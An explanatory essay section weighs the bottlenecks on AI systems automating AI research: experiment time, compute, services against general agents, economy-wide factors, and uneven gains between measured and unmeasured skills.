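Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that the slowest part will be testing ideas against the world. Luuk simulated agents whose intelligence improved only their choice of which hypothesis to test, where some discoveries depended on earlier ones. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis available finished in 9.4 units of time in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one, where tests took 100 times as long. An agent that chose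 the best hypothesis 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise chose at random, finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as one that chose the best 10 per cent of the time. The advantage was smallest when there were no dead ends, because even a poor chooser then wasted little time. Requiring slow official approval for some steps in the digital setting reduced the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8.

The advantage can be at most the ratio of the two agents' levels. That ratio is nine here, but nobody knows what level to assign to people. If human researchers pick the best hypothesis on one attempt in a thousand, the limit is 900. The model also leaves out the ability to find a quicker or cheaper test that answers the same question, which is an important part of experimental skill.

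Luuk accepts that purely digital work has a weaker bottleneck. AI research is partly of this kind. Checking whether a piece of code runs can take seconds, but finding out whether a new training method works on a very large model may take months and a great many chips. Tests on small models give an answer sooner, but it may be wrong for the large model.

An episode at OpenAI offers some evidence about what limits AI research. In August 2026, after signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to training experiments with models of this class fell by 59 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. Researchers quickly found other uses for most of the freed computing power, so they were apparently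 not short of experiments to run. If computing power was the scarcer input, agents that chose better experiments would have helped more than agents that proposed additional ones.

### Many services or one general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that AI could automate AI research without any single general agent. He described many services, each with a bounded task. One might propose designs for a network, another prepare the data, and others train and test the network. Together they would improve AI technology, including the services themselves, although no service would have knowledge of the whole process or a goal of improving itself. The collection could also perform a broad range of tasks, because it could develop a new service whenever someone needed one.

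This would satisfy Chalmers's argument. Unlike a hundred existing programs joined by a switch, the collection could handle unfamiliar tasks by developing new services. The service that develops them would be the hard part, because it would have to work out what a new task requires and judge whether the resulting service was any good. Those abilities look much like general intelligence, even if several programs share them.

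Current practice partly fits Drexler's picture. OpenAI's researchers run several agents at once, each on a limited job, and people connect the results. But the agents are general language models, and the same model can write code in one session and monitor a training run in another. This is practical because an agent that investigates a failed training run has to read the records, remember what the experiment was for, change the code and explain the change. Four specialised services would have to pass all that information to one another. Improving a general model also helps with many jobs at once, as OpenAI found when o3 outperformed its specialised programming system. Drexler seems to have predicted how companies would organise the work more accurately than what kind of system would do it.

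Genewein and colleagues describe four paths to superintelligence, which could happen together: making present systems larger, finding new kinds of design, recursive improvement, and forming a collective of AI systems. They characterise superintelligence by comparing it with large human organisations, so a collective could qualify even if no single member did.

They also discuss what could slow these paths down. High-quality training data may run out, although systems can generate more by acting in simulations and in the real world. Each step in capability may need exponentially more computing power. The strongest systems may be very expensive to run, and people may remain necessary for some tasks, which would hold up the rest. However, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion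 today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They say it is unknown when the obstacles would start to dominate.

### Individual ability and the wider economy

The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that cognitive ability is the main thing holding progress back. He distinguishes intelligence as an individual's cognitive abilities from intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Building a skyscraper or sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes the second kind, which Vinding locates in whole economies. It depends on mines, factories, instruments and institutions as well as on clever people.

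Vinding's main evidence is historical. Human brains have not grown in the last 20,000 years, and some groups who lived before then may have had brains 15 to 20 per cent larger than today's average. Yet by the estimates he uses, world output per person was only 50 per cent higher in 1500 than in 20,000 BC, and then rose more than tenfold by 1950. He attributes this growth to tools and accumulated culture, with each generation of tools helping people to make the next. He therefore sees recursive improvement as a process that has been under way across the economy for centuries. He expects growth to roughly follow its existing trend even after AI surpasses people at every cognitive task, because other bottlenecks will remain.

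Growth has accelerated enormously in the past without any rise in individual ability, so there is no historical evidence of what a large rise would do. Vinding also thinks that some important technologies are near their physical limits, such as electric motors, which are often about 90 per cent efficient. A commenter replied that this example was unrepresentative. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, and real ones deliver about four. Crushing rock is about 1 per cent efficient.

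Vinding's argument is strongest against forecasts that the whole economy will double within months. AI research has fewer inputs than the world economy, though it still needs chips, electricity and data. His distinction also helps in interpreting the company figures. METR measured how fast Anthropic improves its models, and that pace depends on the company's thousands of chips, large stock of code and many skilled staff. A company without these would not reach the same pace if it were given the same model, and its own pace might not double at all.

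### Skills without clear scores

If AI systems speed up AI research, the gains may still be mostly in skills that researchers can measure. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and models did worse on its tests of judgement. The transfer experiments suggest that practice on tasks with checkable answers improves other abilities less than the practised ones, at least in small models.

Automated research is another reason for unevenness, because researchers keep the changes that raise a score. Suppose an AI system tries many changes to a training method and keeps the one that most improves a measured skill. The changes also affect an unmeasured skill, and the two effects correlate at 0.5 in one case and 0.1 in another. If both effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average gains, in standard deviations, are as follows.

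| Changes tried | Measured skill | Unmeasured skill, correlation 0.5 | Unmeasured skill, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.32 |

The unmeasured skill improves whenever the correlation is positive, but it improves less than the measured skill, and trying more changes does not close the gap. With a correlation of zero, it would not improve at all, however much research the system did. The table also shows that extra work has diminishing returns, since trying 1,000 changes takes ten times as much work as trying 100 but raises the gain by less than a third.

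How much a research advance improves general ability depends on the type of research. A way to predict text with less compute should help with nearly everything a language model does, since pretraining supports all its later skills, but a better method for checking proofs may help little outside mathematics. Companies that want quick, measurable gains have reason to favour narrower research, although they also profit from models that are useful for ordinary work.

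AI researchers could instead work on the measurement problem. Reward models already turn people's judgements of conversation into a score, and an automated researcher could build similar scores for management, teaching or choosing research projects. It would still need examples of good and bad decisions and their results. For some skills, such as selecting staff, those results take years to appear.
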